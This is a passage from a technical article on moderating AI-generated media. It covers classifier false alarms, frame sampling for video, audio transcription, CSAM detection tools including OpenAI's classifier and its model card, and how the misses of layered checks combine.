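Whether a flag on a work of art is a false alarm depends on the product. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form, but they labelled it as unsafe, so in their results a classifier is wrong if it passes a painted nude. For an app that teaches art history, passing the painting would be correct, and a classifier trained to catch more painted nudity would be worse. Developers who need a separate rule for art can use Rekognition to identify illustrations.

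News pictures caused few false alarms in the main test. Rekognition flagged 1.4% to 2.3% of the images made from ordinary news captions as violent, depending on the image model, and OpenAI's service flagged 0.1% to 0.8%. The raters found violence in only 0.4% of the sample they checked, so most of Rekognition's flags were probably wrong. On a site that illustrated 1,000 stories a day, Rekognition would flag about 18 pictures and OpenAI's service about three. But the captions covered all kinds of news, and the rate for war reporting would surely be higher.

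A general model with a written policy isn't necessarily more careful. In tests by Google's team, GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but only 40% of the images it flagged were violent under the policy. The policy banned shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence, and the model apparently flagged much milder images too. When the team relabelled part of the *UnsafeBench* collection under this policy, far fewer images counted as violent, and GPT-4o mini flagged 37.5% of the harmless ones. *ShieldGemma 2* reports a rate of only 4.1% for Google's own model, which had the advantage of being trained on the same policy. GPT-4o mini is an old model. GPT-5.4 flagged none of the 200 harmless posters and documents, which suggests that newer models are more discriminating, although those images weren't bloody.

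Medical pictures often show wounds or scars. An illustration of an operation shows cut flesh, and a guide for nurses may need to show scars from self-harm. OpenAI's service and Rekognition both check for injuries, so either could correctly flag such pictures under its own rules and still block something useful. SafeSearch rates medical content separately from violence, so a developer could allow violent-looking pictures that it also rates as medical. That would help a textbook publisher, but in a general-purpose generator it would also allow gore in a clinical setting.

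Little has been published on how often the services flag medical images. A low threshold would help OpenAI's service catch self-harm, but it is also the setting most likely to block the nurses' guide. A medical publisher should run a few hundred of its own illustrations through the service before choosing a threshold.

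## Generated video and audio

Unlike a still image, a video shows a sequence of events and usually has sound. Suppose someone generates a clip in which a man loosens the brake cable on his neighbour's bicycle and the neighbour rides down a steep hill. A voice says, "Two turns to the left and he won't notice until the bottom." The clip shows how to injure someone, but a still of the man with a spanner beside the bicycle would look like a repair, and the spoken sentence alone could refer to many things.

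Developers can moderate a generated video clip in three main ways. They can score individual frames as images, which loses the sound and the order of events. They can transcribe the speech and score the text, which loses the picture and all other sounds. Or they can give the whole clip to a model that accepts video. The model then receives all the information in the clip, but it may not use all of it, and this method may cost more.

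### Sampling frames

Amazon Rekognition samples two frames a second from a stored video and scores them with the same model it uses for images, according to AWS's *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API*. Google's video service also checks individual frames for adult content and does not analyze the audio, according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos*. The frames in that page's sample output are about a second apart. A smaller vendor, Moderation API, samples one frame a second by default and lets customers shorten the interval to half a second.

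A short harmful moment can fall between two frames. If the moment lasts d seconds, the gap between frames is g seconds and d is shorter than g, the chance that no frame lands in the moment is:

1 − d/g

With one frame a second, the service therefore misses a half-second shot of nudity half the time, however good its image classifier is. Two frames a second would always include the shot. But denser sampling costs more, and it also raises false alarms if the program blocks a clip whenever any frame gets a flag. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless frames and its errors are independent, the share of harmless clips with at least one flag among n frames is:

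1 − (1 − f)^n

The table applies both formulas to a ten-second clip, with a 1% false-positive rate per frame and the $0.001 per-image price from AWS's comparison.

| Frames a second | Frames scored | Chance of missing a half-second moment | Cost per clip | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 90% | $0.002 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | $0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 0% | $0.02 | 18% |
| 24 (every frame) | 240 | 0% | $0.24 | 91% |

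The last column is a worst case. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a classifier that mistakes one frame of a beach scene for nudity will probably make the same mistake on the next, and its errors will be concentrated in a few clips. The true figure for 240 frames could be far below 91%, but it would still be higher than the figure for ten frames.

The third column is too optimistic, because the classifier also has to classify the sampled frame correctly. In the test with 1,500 generated images, Rekognition caught 71% of the sexual ones. At that detection rate, sampling one frame a second would catch only about 35% of half-second shots.

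A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flagged frame. *VBench++* (2024), a benchmark for video generators, counts a clip as unsafe only if its detectors flag more than half the frames. As a moderation rule, this would pass a clip with nine seconds of harmless footage and one second of gore, though it may be reasonable for comparing generators. A less drastic rule is to require two flagged frames in a row. At two frames a second, this would remove isolated false alarms and still catch anything that lasts a full second, but it would miss the half-second shot.

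AWS compared its video service with sending frames to its image service, using 200 videos totaling about 71 hours. The video service cost $427. Sending two frames a second to the image service cost $677, including the computing needed to extract them, and one frame a second cost $338. AWS says the two services were about equally accurate at the same sampling rate, but it doesn't give the error rates. It also warns that sampling less often can miss content that appears between frames.

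Most generated clips are short, and the image service is faster for short videos. For videos under 90 seconds, it took an average of 8 seconds, while the video service took 24 because it puts jobs in a queue. A developer whose users are waiting for a ten-second clip may therefore do better to send individual frames to the image service.

### Harm in the order of events

Scoring every frame would not help with the bicycle clip. If the ride came first, the same frames would show a man repairing his neighbour's brakes. A program that blocks a clip when any frame exceeds the threshold ignores the order of the frames, so it has to block both versions or neither.

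*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters to people. The researchers generated clips from benchmark prompts about harmful actions, many of which break down into innocent-looking steps, and checked eight of each clip's 97 frames with the open classifier Q16. They selected 61 clips that passed this check but that a model reading the frames in order had judged harmful. They showed these clips and 64 harmless ones to 110 people in one of five forms. A harm rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

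| Form | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Video with frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Video reversed | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The first four rows used the same pictures or pictures from the same clip, so the drop from 70.6% to 16.0% is good evidence that people recognized the harm from the order of the frames. In the second row, people who saw eight stills blocked nearly as many clips as people who watched the video. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that judging frames separately loses more information than reducing the video to a few frames. A developer could send several frames in one request to a general model and ask what happens in them.

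Scoring all 97 frames caught only 35 of the 107 harmful clips that had passed the eight-frame check. In the other 72, no frame exceeded the threshold. Even a stronger image model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL, flagged only 24% of a sample of 29 such clips when it received one frame at a time.

These figures come from a version of a typical frame check that Cao and colleagues built from open software, not from any company's service. They set its threshold using only 30 harmless clips, and a different threshold could change the exact shares a lot. The 61 clips were also a selection of failures, not a sample of generated video. The argument about order applies to any service that uses the highest frame score, but how often it matters depends on what users ask for. It matters little for nudity, which a single frame usually shows.

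Zhang, Jiang and colleagues make a similar criticism in *VSG-Safe*, saying that existing checks often miss illegal activities and threats. Their research system records the people and objects in a clip and how they relate to one another across frames. It had an average F1 score of 97.6% in tests that included videos they had collected themselves. The problem may therefore be solvable, though this result is not evidence about any vendor's product.

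### Giving a model the whole clip

A model can accept video and still be nearly insensitive to the order of its frames. Cao and colleagues tested X-CLIP, which measures how well a video matches a description, on 168 real clips of people in action. The average match score was 0.2429 with the frames in order and 0.2430 with them shuffled. A moderation check built on this model would do no better with the bicycle clip than a check of individual frames.

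General models that accept video can combine the picture with the soundtrack, which some clips require. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) tested how much each kind of input helps. For each of France, Italy and Sweden, two native speakers labelled 100 TikTok videos, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 300 videos. Agreement between the model and the people, corrected for chance, was 0.17 when the model received only the caption and transcript, 0.38 when it received the video file, and 0.42 when it received eight frames with the caption and transcript.

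The difference between 0.38 and 0.42 could be due to chance, but the video file cost about twice as much per request, so eight frames with text seem like better value for this model. In a larger sample without human labels, the two methods gave somewhat different results. The model flagged more videos as sexually suggestive or graphic when it had the video file, and more as harassment when it had the frames and text.

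Neither method agreed closely with people. Saffari and Pierri used 13 categories, some of which depend heavily on judgement, so part of the disagreement may come from the task. Gemini's safety filter blocked the assessment of about 1% of the videos, including some of the most explicit, so a program that treated a block as a pass would let through some of the worst content. The videos were real, many with people talking to the camera, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is no longer a leading model, so the comparison between inputs is more useful to a developer than the scores.

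Sampling eight frames also works better for short clips than for long ones. The frames are 1.25 seconds apart in a ten-second clip but 15 seconds apart in a two-minute video, which leaves an 80% chance of missing a three-second scene.

### Tests of commercial services on video

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how well a commercial moderation service detects harm in generated video. The closest is *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), which tested Microsoft's video moderation API on real clips. The API's accuracy was 67% for sexual content, 35% for abuse, 21% for extremism and 17% for violence. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 82%, 32%, 25% and 48% respectively. *SafeWatch* also reports results for GPT-4o and other models on generated videos, but none for Microsoft's API. The API was presumably part of the older product that Microsoft is retiring, so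 the figures are a poor guide to what developers can buy today.

*Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested general models on every tenth frame of 800 real clips, half of them violent. The study excluded OpenAI's moderation model because the model didn't accept several images at once. GPT-4o missed only one of the 400 violent clips but wrongly flagged 49 of the 400 normal ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made 18 errors of each kind. These models are now old, and fights filmed by surveillance cameras are a fairly easy case.

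OpenAI has published results on generated video, but they cover the safeguards built into its own generator. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a system that scanned video frames, written scene descriptions and audio transcripts, and included a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies. To test the system, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts intended to produce forbidden content and ran them through a version of Sora 2 that didn't refuse requests. Depending on the category, the safeguards blocked from 95.1% (violence) to 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe videos. They also blocked 5.4% of the harmless videos in the self-harm test, the highest rate of any category.

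These are good results, but OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the policies and did the grading. Developers who send frames from another generator to OpenAI's free moderation API can't assume they'll get the same protection, because the API doesn't include the scene descriptions, the transcripts or the reasoning model.

Some vendors advertise their accuracy at a different task, telling generated or manipulated videos from real ones. Sightengine reports an AUC-ROC of 0.978 on this task in a French defence ministry challenge with 40,000 videos, ahead of several competitors. The developer of a video generator already knows that its videos are generated, and such a detector would give a cartoon about kittens the same result as the bicycle clip.

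The tests on single images are therefore the best available guide. They are fairly relevant to Rekognition, since the same model scores both images and video. Recall could be higher on video because the model has several chances to recognise something that stays on screen, but motion blur could lower it. Checking more frames with the same service wouldn't make up for what it doesn't examine about hate, frame order or sound.

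### Transcribing speech

Developers who moderate audio usually start with a transcript, because text services are cheap and cover the most categories. A text-to-speech product already has a script, so the developer can check that instead and avoid transcription errors. A model that generates speech directly, or a video generator that adds its own dialogue, may not supply a script, so the developer has to transcribe the audio.

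Transcription errors add to the text service's errors. If the transcription gets the crucial words right in 90% of harmful clips and the text service flags 90% of those, together they catch 81%.

The best test of commercial services on synthetic speech is by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*. They used text-to-speech software to convert abusive, sexual and spam texts from existing collections into audio. They began with 100 clips for each service and type of content. The table shows how many clips they kept for later tests. The kept clips appear to be the ones the service flagged.

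| Service | Language | Abuse or insults | Sexual content | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | English | 88 | 99 | – |
| Gladia | English | 79 | 60 | – |
| NextData | Chinese | 96 | 97 | 48 |
| Baidu | Chinese | 86 | 97 | 50 |
| Tencent | Chinese | – | 53 | 33 |

AssemblyAI caught 99 of the 100 sexual clips and Gladia caught 60, so the choice of service matters. With a sample this small, Gladia's true recall could plausibly be from about 50% to 69%, still far below AssemblyAI's. The low numbers for spam probably have little to do with sound, because a text service would also have trouble with a false advertisement in ordinary words.

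Wang and colleagues concluded from the services' behaviour that most of them transcribe the speech and then moderate the text. The test can't show which of the two steps failed when a service missed a clip, and it gives no false-positive rates for the commercial services. The clips were texts read aloud by a synthetic voice, which makes them easier to transcribe than a shouted argument with music in the background. When the researchers altered the sound but kept the speech understandable to people, all five services missed some clips they had caught before.

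### What a transcript leaves out

Tone can reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing the transcript. "Enjoy your ride", for example, can be a pleasantry or a threat. Amazon's toxicity detection may help, since AWS says it can detect toxicity in tone as well as in words. Wang and colleagues didn't test it, and there seems to be no independent evidence on how it handles synthetic voices, whose tone may not match their words.

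Sound generators can produce harmful audio that contains no speech, such as screams, gunfire or the sounds of sex, and a transcript of such a clip would be empty. *TTA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate audio from text, includes prompts for hateful, violent, sexual, shocking and illegal content that rely on sound more than on words. It treats these sounds as a separate problem from toxic speech, and found little earlier research and no suitable data on them. The benchmark measures how often generators produce such sounds, not how often moderation services detect them, so developers of sound-effects generators have almost no published evidence on detection. A service made for speech may be of little use to them.

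Background sound can also make alarming words harmless. If someone shouts "Get him before he reaches the door!" over the beeps of an arcade game, a transcript might trigger a violence flag that a listener would dismiss. *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses cases like this, where the words are harmful by themselves but the setting makes them benign, to test whether audio language models refuse such requests unnecessarily. The same cases would be a good test of moderation by transcript, which can do well on them only by missing real threats with the same wording.

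A transcript also doesn't show whose voice it is. If a user clones a head teacher's voice and has it announce that school is closed tomorrow, the text is as harmless as that of a real announcement. Scoring the sound directly might not help, because Amazon's toxicity detection has no category for imitation. The product has to control whose voice or face people can use. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it blocked videos of real people who hadn't agreed to the use of their likeness.

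Checking the picture and the transcript separately still misses what they mean together. The frames of the bicycle clip show a repair, and the transcript mentions neither brakes nor a bicycle, so both checks would probably pass it. The simplest improvement is to send a few frames and the transcript to a general model in one request, as Saffari and Pierri did.

### Moderating video as it is generated

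The developer of an ordinary video generator can check each finished clip before anyone watches it, but a live generator shows the video while the model is still making it. In September 2026, Runway, a company that makes video generators, described a moderation system it had designed and tested for its coming live models. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the system's three stages.

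Runway checks the user's prompt and any uploads, and generation starts only if they pass. While the video plays, the system sends frames to CoPE-B, a classifier from the company Zentropi, and stops the stream if the classifier finds a violation. CoPE-B has about 25 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time, so it is fast, taking less than half a second per review on average. Finally, Runway checks the whole video before the user can download or share it, because a frame that seems fine alone may be a problem in context.

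Viewers can still see harmful content briefly. McDowell says it may appear for less than a second before the stream stops, and elsewhere says under half a second. The shorter figure seems to cover only the review. If the system sent a frame every half-second, for example, harmful content that appeared just after one frame could stay on screen for half a second before the next was sent, then for up to another half-second during the review. Half a second is the average review time, so some reviews will take longer.

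In Runway's tests, the first stage stopped most of the worst content. Borderline requests passed it more often, and some briefly showed forbidden material, such as bare breasts, before the stream stopped. That is a minor failure for an adult who has asked for something suggestive, but it would be more serious in an app for children. The developer of such an app might prefer to delay the stream by a second and check each frame before showing it.

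Runway hasn't published the system's miss rate or false-positive rate. False alarms are a bigger nuisance in a live stream than in a short clip, because a stream has more frames and each mistake interrupts the user. At two frames a second, a five-minute stream has 600 frames. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless frame in a thousand, up to 45% of harmless streams would stop at least once.

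The final check protects people the user might share the video with, but it comes too late to stop the user from watching it. If someone asked a live generator for the bicycle clip, each frame could pass, and the user would see all the instructions before the final check could block the download.

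## Detecting child sexual abuse imagery

In most countries, developers cannot legally collect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to test how well a service detects it, as they could with violent images, because possessing it is a crime. The law also limits how developers can test their own image generators. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) says that Runway tests its models for this risk "to the extent legally permissible". Developers therefore need specialist tools and depend on what vendors disclose about those tools.

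They also have less choice about what to do with confirmed CSAM. US federal law requires online services that become aware of apparent CSAM to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs the CyberTipline reporting hub. The law doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* notes that obligations vary between countries, and that OpenAI's general moderation model can't replace a dedicated tool because it scores sexual content involving minors only in text.

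### Matching known images

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with the hashes of known illegal files. The service doing the comparison needs only the list of hashes, so it doesn't have to hold the illegal images.

The usual method, perceptual hashing, still works after someone resizes or compresses a picture. It turns each picture into a fingerprint, such as 256 ones and zeros that record the pattern of light and dark. The fingerprint of a smaller copy might differ from the original's in ten places. An unrelated picture's fingerprint would differ in about 128, because two unrelated sequences match by chance in about half their places. A program that accepts up to 30 differences as a match would recognise the copy and ignore the unrelated picture.

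Fingerprint matching normally misses newly generated CSAM because the list contains no original for it to match. A fingerprint records the layout of one picture, not what the picture shows, so a generated image of a lighthouse won't normally match any existing photograph of a lighthouse. Allowing larger differences between fingerprints wouldn't solve the problem, because the program would start matching unrelated pictures.

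Developers need both the matching technology and a list of hashes, and not every supplier provides both. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends technologies including Meta's PDQ and YouTube's CSAI Match, which is for video. The most widely used is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, supply hash lists, and NCMEC's include one of AI-generated material. A generated image can therefore be matched, but only after someone has found it, confirmed it and added its hash to a list.

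That makes hash matching useful for a site where people share files, but of little use for checking what an image generator has just produced. It can still check images that users upload for a model to edit or describe. Anthropic checked uploads this way and reported 859 images to NCMEC between April 2024 and March 2025. At the time, the company was still looking for adequate technology to detect new material.

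### Classifiers for new material

A classifier estimates whether an image is CSAM, even if nobody has seen the image before. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build one. A vendor with access to confirmed material, usually through an organisation such as NCMEC, can train a model on it. Other vendors combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids training on illegal images. The combination can miss an image in which either signal is weak, for example because no face is visible. It could also raise false alarms if it mistakes young adults for children. According to the paper, buyers typically can't find out which method a vendor uses.

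Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM exist, and the platforms that disclose which one they use mostly name Thorn's or Google's. Thorn, an American non-profit that develops child-safety technology, offers generative AI companies hash matching and a classifier for checking training data, inputs and outputs. The moderation company Hive also offers developers a classifier made with Thorn. The table compares these services with the classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026.

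| Classifier | Media | Result | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn's, through Hive | Images, video | Scores for CSAM, pornography and other content | Commercial |
| Google Content Safety API | Images, video | Priority for human review | Free, on approval |
| OpenAI | Images | Signal for suspected CSAM and another for suspected AI generation | Free, on approval |

In a sample result in Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference*, a file scores 0.98 for CSAM and 0.01 for each of the other two classes. The separate pornography score helps services that allow legal adult content, where a simple nudity detector would flag far too much. Reviewers can use Google's priority levels to decide which files to open first, but the levels aren't probabilities, so developers can't use them directly to estimate how many flags will be wrong.

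Thorn's classifier also improves with use by learning from each flagged file that a moderator confirms, according to Safe Online's *AI CSAM Classifier*. This feedback covers only flagged files, so it may do little to help the classifier detect kinds of images it regularly misses.

### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI announced its classifier on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it using restricted data from past cases. OpenAI (2026) also published the first model card for a CSAM classifier. A model card describes how a model was made, how well it performed in tests and where it is weak.

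OpenAI describes the classifier as the first widely available one with a specific signal for images that may be AI-generated. Investigators have limited time to find the files that could lead them to a child in danger, and the growing number of synthetic images makes this harder. But a generated image can also show a real child, including one who is being abused. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) warns investigators not to move on just because a file is synthetic. The signal therefore gives reviewers useful extra information, but a program shouldn't use it to dismiss a file. It is most useful for uploads, since developers checking the output of their own image generator already know it is synthetic.

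#### Half as many flags

OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on labelled images held back from training, and online, on images users had uploaded, where it compared the classifier with its existing tool. OpenAI estimated that switching would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The existing tool may have been Thorn's, since OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes running Thorn's classifier on uploads.

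If the existing tool flags F images and T of them are abusive, its precision is T/F. The new classifier finds the same T images with only 0.52F flags, so its precision is:

T / 0.52F ≈ 1.92 × T/F

This is why OpenAI could also report that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is the same finding expressed another way. In the table's example, 200 of the existing tool's 1,000 flags are correct.

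| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 200 | 200 |
| False alarms | 800 | 320 |
| Precision | 20% | 38% |

No more than about 52% of the existing tool's flags can have been correct, because the new classifier can't find more abusive images than it flags. But the 48% figure isn't enough to work out the precision of either tool. If only 20 of the first 1,000 flags had been correct, precision would still have roughly doubled, from 2% to about 4%.

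Halving the flags helps reviewers, who have less to look at and fewer innocent users' pictures to open. But the number of flags doesn't show how many abusive images each tool missed. In the example, each tool would have caught 80% of the abusive images if users had uploaded 250 and 10% if they had uploaded 2,000, and its number of flags would have been the same in either case.

Precision in the offline evaluation can also differ greatly from precision on real traffic, where abusive images are much rarer. The model card explains this difference, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, was a partner in the launch.

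#### What partners found

Three companies reported results from early tests, each using a different measure.

| Company | Result | Closest standard measure |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision, for high-confidence flags only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | None, since a ban also depends on company policy |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall, for that type of image only |

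The result from fal, which hosts image and video generators, is impressive for such a rare harm. But it covers only the classifier's most confident flags, and precision was presumably lower among the rest. Some of the other 28% may also have been correct, if the reviewers counted known material separately.

SafetyKit's result suggests that the classifier isn't limited to realistic photographs, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases tested. If the classifier detected 18 out of 20, for example, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. A developer whose users make a lot of cartoons would also need to know how often the classifier flags harmless ones, which recall doesn't measure. The developer can legally test that on harmless pictures from its own product.

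#### Differences between groups

The model card's most worrying figures concern race. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the offline evaluation, the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. At those rates, the classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abusive images tagged as showing Black children and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 in the other groups, so it would be about two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image of a Black child.

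Rodriguez and colleagues add that this holds only if the test set is realistic. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the results may not apply in countries where people use different categories. The cause is unclear. The training data could contain too few images of Black children, or the images in the test could differ in other ways, such as picture quality.

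A developer can't do much about the gap. Setting a lower threshold only for Black children would require a second model to guess each child's race, and that model would make errors too. Lowering the threshold for everyone would probably catch more images in every group, but reviewers would have more false alarms to check.

Other tools may well have the same problem. According to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*, researchers at REPHRAIN, a British research centre, found that existing CSAM detection tools often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. OpenAI's classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, another group for whom missed cases are especially serious.

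#### Video

OpenAI hadn't tested the classifier on video when it published the card, and this gap is becoming more important. The IWF identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025 (IWF, 2026), although AI-generated material was still a relatively small share of all reports. These counts depend partly on how hard people look, but better detection alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

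Developers of video generators could send frames to OpenAI's classifier, but no published figures show how well that works. Thorn's and Google's classifiers accept video, but neither has a model card.

### From a flag to a report

OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST says free tools that detect new CSAM normally set the same condition. This condition keeps the detectors away from people who might misuse them, but it could also exclude small companies with no safety staff. ROOST's free software, Coop, is meant to help companies meet it. Coop includes review queues, decision records and NCMEC reporting, and it can run OpenAI's and Google's classifiers along with hash matching. Companies still have to find and train the reviewers.

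Human review matters more here than for most harms because a mistaken report could lead the police to an innocent person. Runway reviews every flag manually and reports confirmed cases. It checks all user-provided content with hash lists and a CSAM classifier, and uses other classifiers to detect attempts to generate CSAM. In 2025 it sent 516 reports to NCMEC.

A useful report identifies the user as well as the file. OpenAI advises developers to link every upload to a user from the start and to include as much information as possible in a report, such as IP addresses and device IDs. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement, and these details help it send each case to the right jurisdiction. Developers should keep records in case the police ask for them. OpenAI also recommends deciding in advance who handles urgent cases, and giving reviewers training and well-being support.

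The number of reports a company sends is a poor measure of how well its detection works. A company may send several reports about one user or file, as OpenAI explains in its figures for the first half of 2025, and one report may include many files. A better classifier may also lead to more reports without any increase in abuse. ROOST says that thousands of registered companies report too little or nothing, so a low number can mean that a company isn't looking for this imagery.

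### Whether vendors should publish error rates

Before OpenAI's card, a company had almost no information to help it choose a CSAM classifier. Seven months before the card, François and colleagues said that organisations routinely gave up on child-safety tools because they couldn't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. They also argued that this lack of information had halted some child-safety programmes in the European Union.

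The figures vendors publish are mostly about volume. Thorn says in its *2025 Impact Report* that its customers processed 415.3 billion files and found about 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, or one in every 78,000. These figures show how widely companies use the tools, but not how many suspected files were harmless or how many abusive files the tools missed. Rodriguez and colleagues say that developers of other CSAM classifiers don't publish model cards, and describe them as reluctant to be the first to do so.

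One objection to publishing is that offenders could use the information to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders look for weaknesses anyway, and that a good system has several layers, so exploiting one weakness isn't enough to evade it. This is convincing for overall error rates, because offenders can't learn from them how to disguise an image, but less so for a detailed list of the images a classifier misses. Vendors therefore still have to decide how specific a card should be.

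Vendors also have no shared test, so the first company to publish its error rates looks bad because nobody can compare them with a competitor's. François and colleagues want vendors to publish imperfect results anyway, and propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF hold a secure test set. Developers would submit models to that body, which would run them on the images and return error rates by type of content, demographic group and origin, so nobody outside it would need access to the material.

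The choice of test images would affect the results. A test based on NCMEC's files could favour OpenAI's classifier, which was trained on NCMEC data, over one trained on Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database. Any fixed set of images would also become outdated as image generators change.

Independent testing is rare in this field. A 2023 evaluation by REPHRAIN, *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection*, describes itself as the first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. It covered five prototypes that the British government funded for encrypted messaging, not the classifiers that developers of image generators can use today.

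According to Rodriguez and colleagues, companies can use OpenAI's card to set thresholds and decide when to involve human reviewers, and researchers can use it to see where the classifier most needs improvement. But neither group can tell from the card whether the classifier is better or worse than Thorn's or Google's, so a company that switched to Thorn because of the racial gap might end up with a larger one.

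The article praises OpenAI, but François, who co-wrote it, is the founding president of ROOST, and OpenAI is one of ROOST's founding partners, according to Maginative's *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group*. The article does draw attention to the card's most damaging result and calls on OpenAI to investigate it. However, OpenAI measured the error rates itself. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

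## What several checks catch together

No check in the earlier tests caught everything, so a developer may want to add a second one. How much the second check helps depends on which items each one misses. Suppose an app makes greeting cards with an image generator, and a user asks for "Uncle Bob after his fall on the ice, realistic". The prompt sounds harmless, but the picture might show a bloody head wound, which an image check could catch. Another user asks for a card making fun of the Polish family next door. The card shows only a man asleep on a ladder, so an image check would probably pass it, but a text check could catch the mockery in the prompt.

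A third user wants a card with a diagram of how to open a neighbour's shed without a key. If neither check has a category for crime, both will pass it.

### How misses combine

The combined recall of two checks is the share of harmful items that at least one of them flags. If r₁ is the recall of the first check and c is the share of its misses that the second one catches, then:

combined recall = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × c

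The second check's overall recall, r₂, doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only through c. If the checks are independent, the second is just as likely to catch an item that the first has missed as any other item. In that case c equals r₂, and the formula becomes:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

If two checks each catch 80% of 1,000 harmful cards, the first misses 200. If the second check is independent, it catches 160 of those, which leaves 40 and gives a combined recall of 96%. But if both checks miss the same 200 cards, the combined recall is still 80%.

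Many pairs of checks probably fall in between. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cards are of a kind neither check covers, like the shed diagram, and misses are independent among the other 900. The table shows how many harmful cards get through in each case.

| Checks, each with 80% recall | Independent misses | Shared blind spot of 100 cards | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 | 200 |
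| Two | 40 | 111 | 200 |
| Three | 8 | 101 | 200 |

With the shared blind spot, the third check removes only ten more misses, and adding more checks like it could not bring the number of misses below 100. A check that has lower recall but covers different categories might help more.

False alarms also add up across checks, as they do across categories. Two checks that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless cards could together block up to 4% of them.

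### ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to work out how often two checks missed the same images. In the prompt check, text classifiers assess a request before generation begins. The image check uses what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, trained to reason about the company's content policies. This model accepts text and images, and it examines the material sent to the generator and then the finished picture before the user sees it.

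OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 pictures from them. An automated grader judged 685 of these to violate OpenAI's policies, based on the consensus of ten judgements per picture. OpenAI then recorded which of the 685 the prompt check and the image check would each have caught. It could measure the overlap because it scored both checks on the same images. In a live product, a request that the prompt check blocks never produces a picture for the image check to examine.

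The prompt check caught 77.2% of the violating images and the image check caught 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1%. The table shows the overlap, calculated from OpenAI's counts.

| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt check missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

If the checks had been independent, they would both have missed about 20 images:

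685 × (156/685) × (87/685) ≈ 20

They actually missed 27. The prompt check caught 78% of the images that the image check caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed, so images that were hard for one check were somewhat harder for the other. The difference is small enough that chance could almost explain it. Adding the prompt check still reduced the misses from 87 to 27.

OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it draws. Of 464 violating images, the prompt check caught 47.8%, the image check caught 76.9%, and the two together caught 87.5%. Both checks missed 58 images, close to the 56 expected if their misses were independent. The lower combined recall therefore came from weaker results for each check, not from more overlap in what they missed.

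OpenAI doesn't explain why each check did worse. Thinking mode may have left the checks with a harder set of images, because it turns many harmful requests into safe pictures, and the requests it detects as harmful may be the ones whose images the checks would have caught easily. OpenAI also ran the same prompts several times to collect enough violating images, so some of the 464 may be near-copies, and the percentages are less certain than they would be with 464 distinct images.

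### Why 96.1% and 99.1% are both correct

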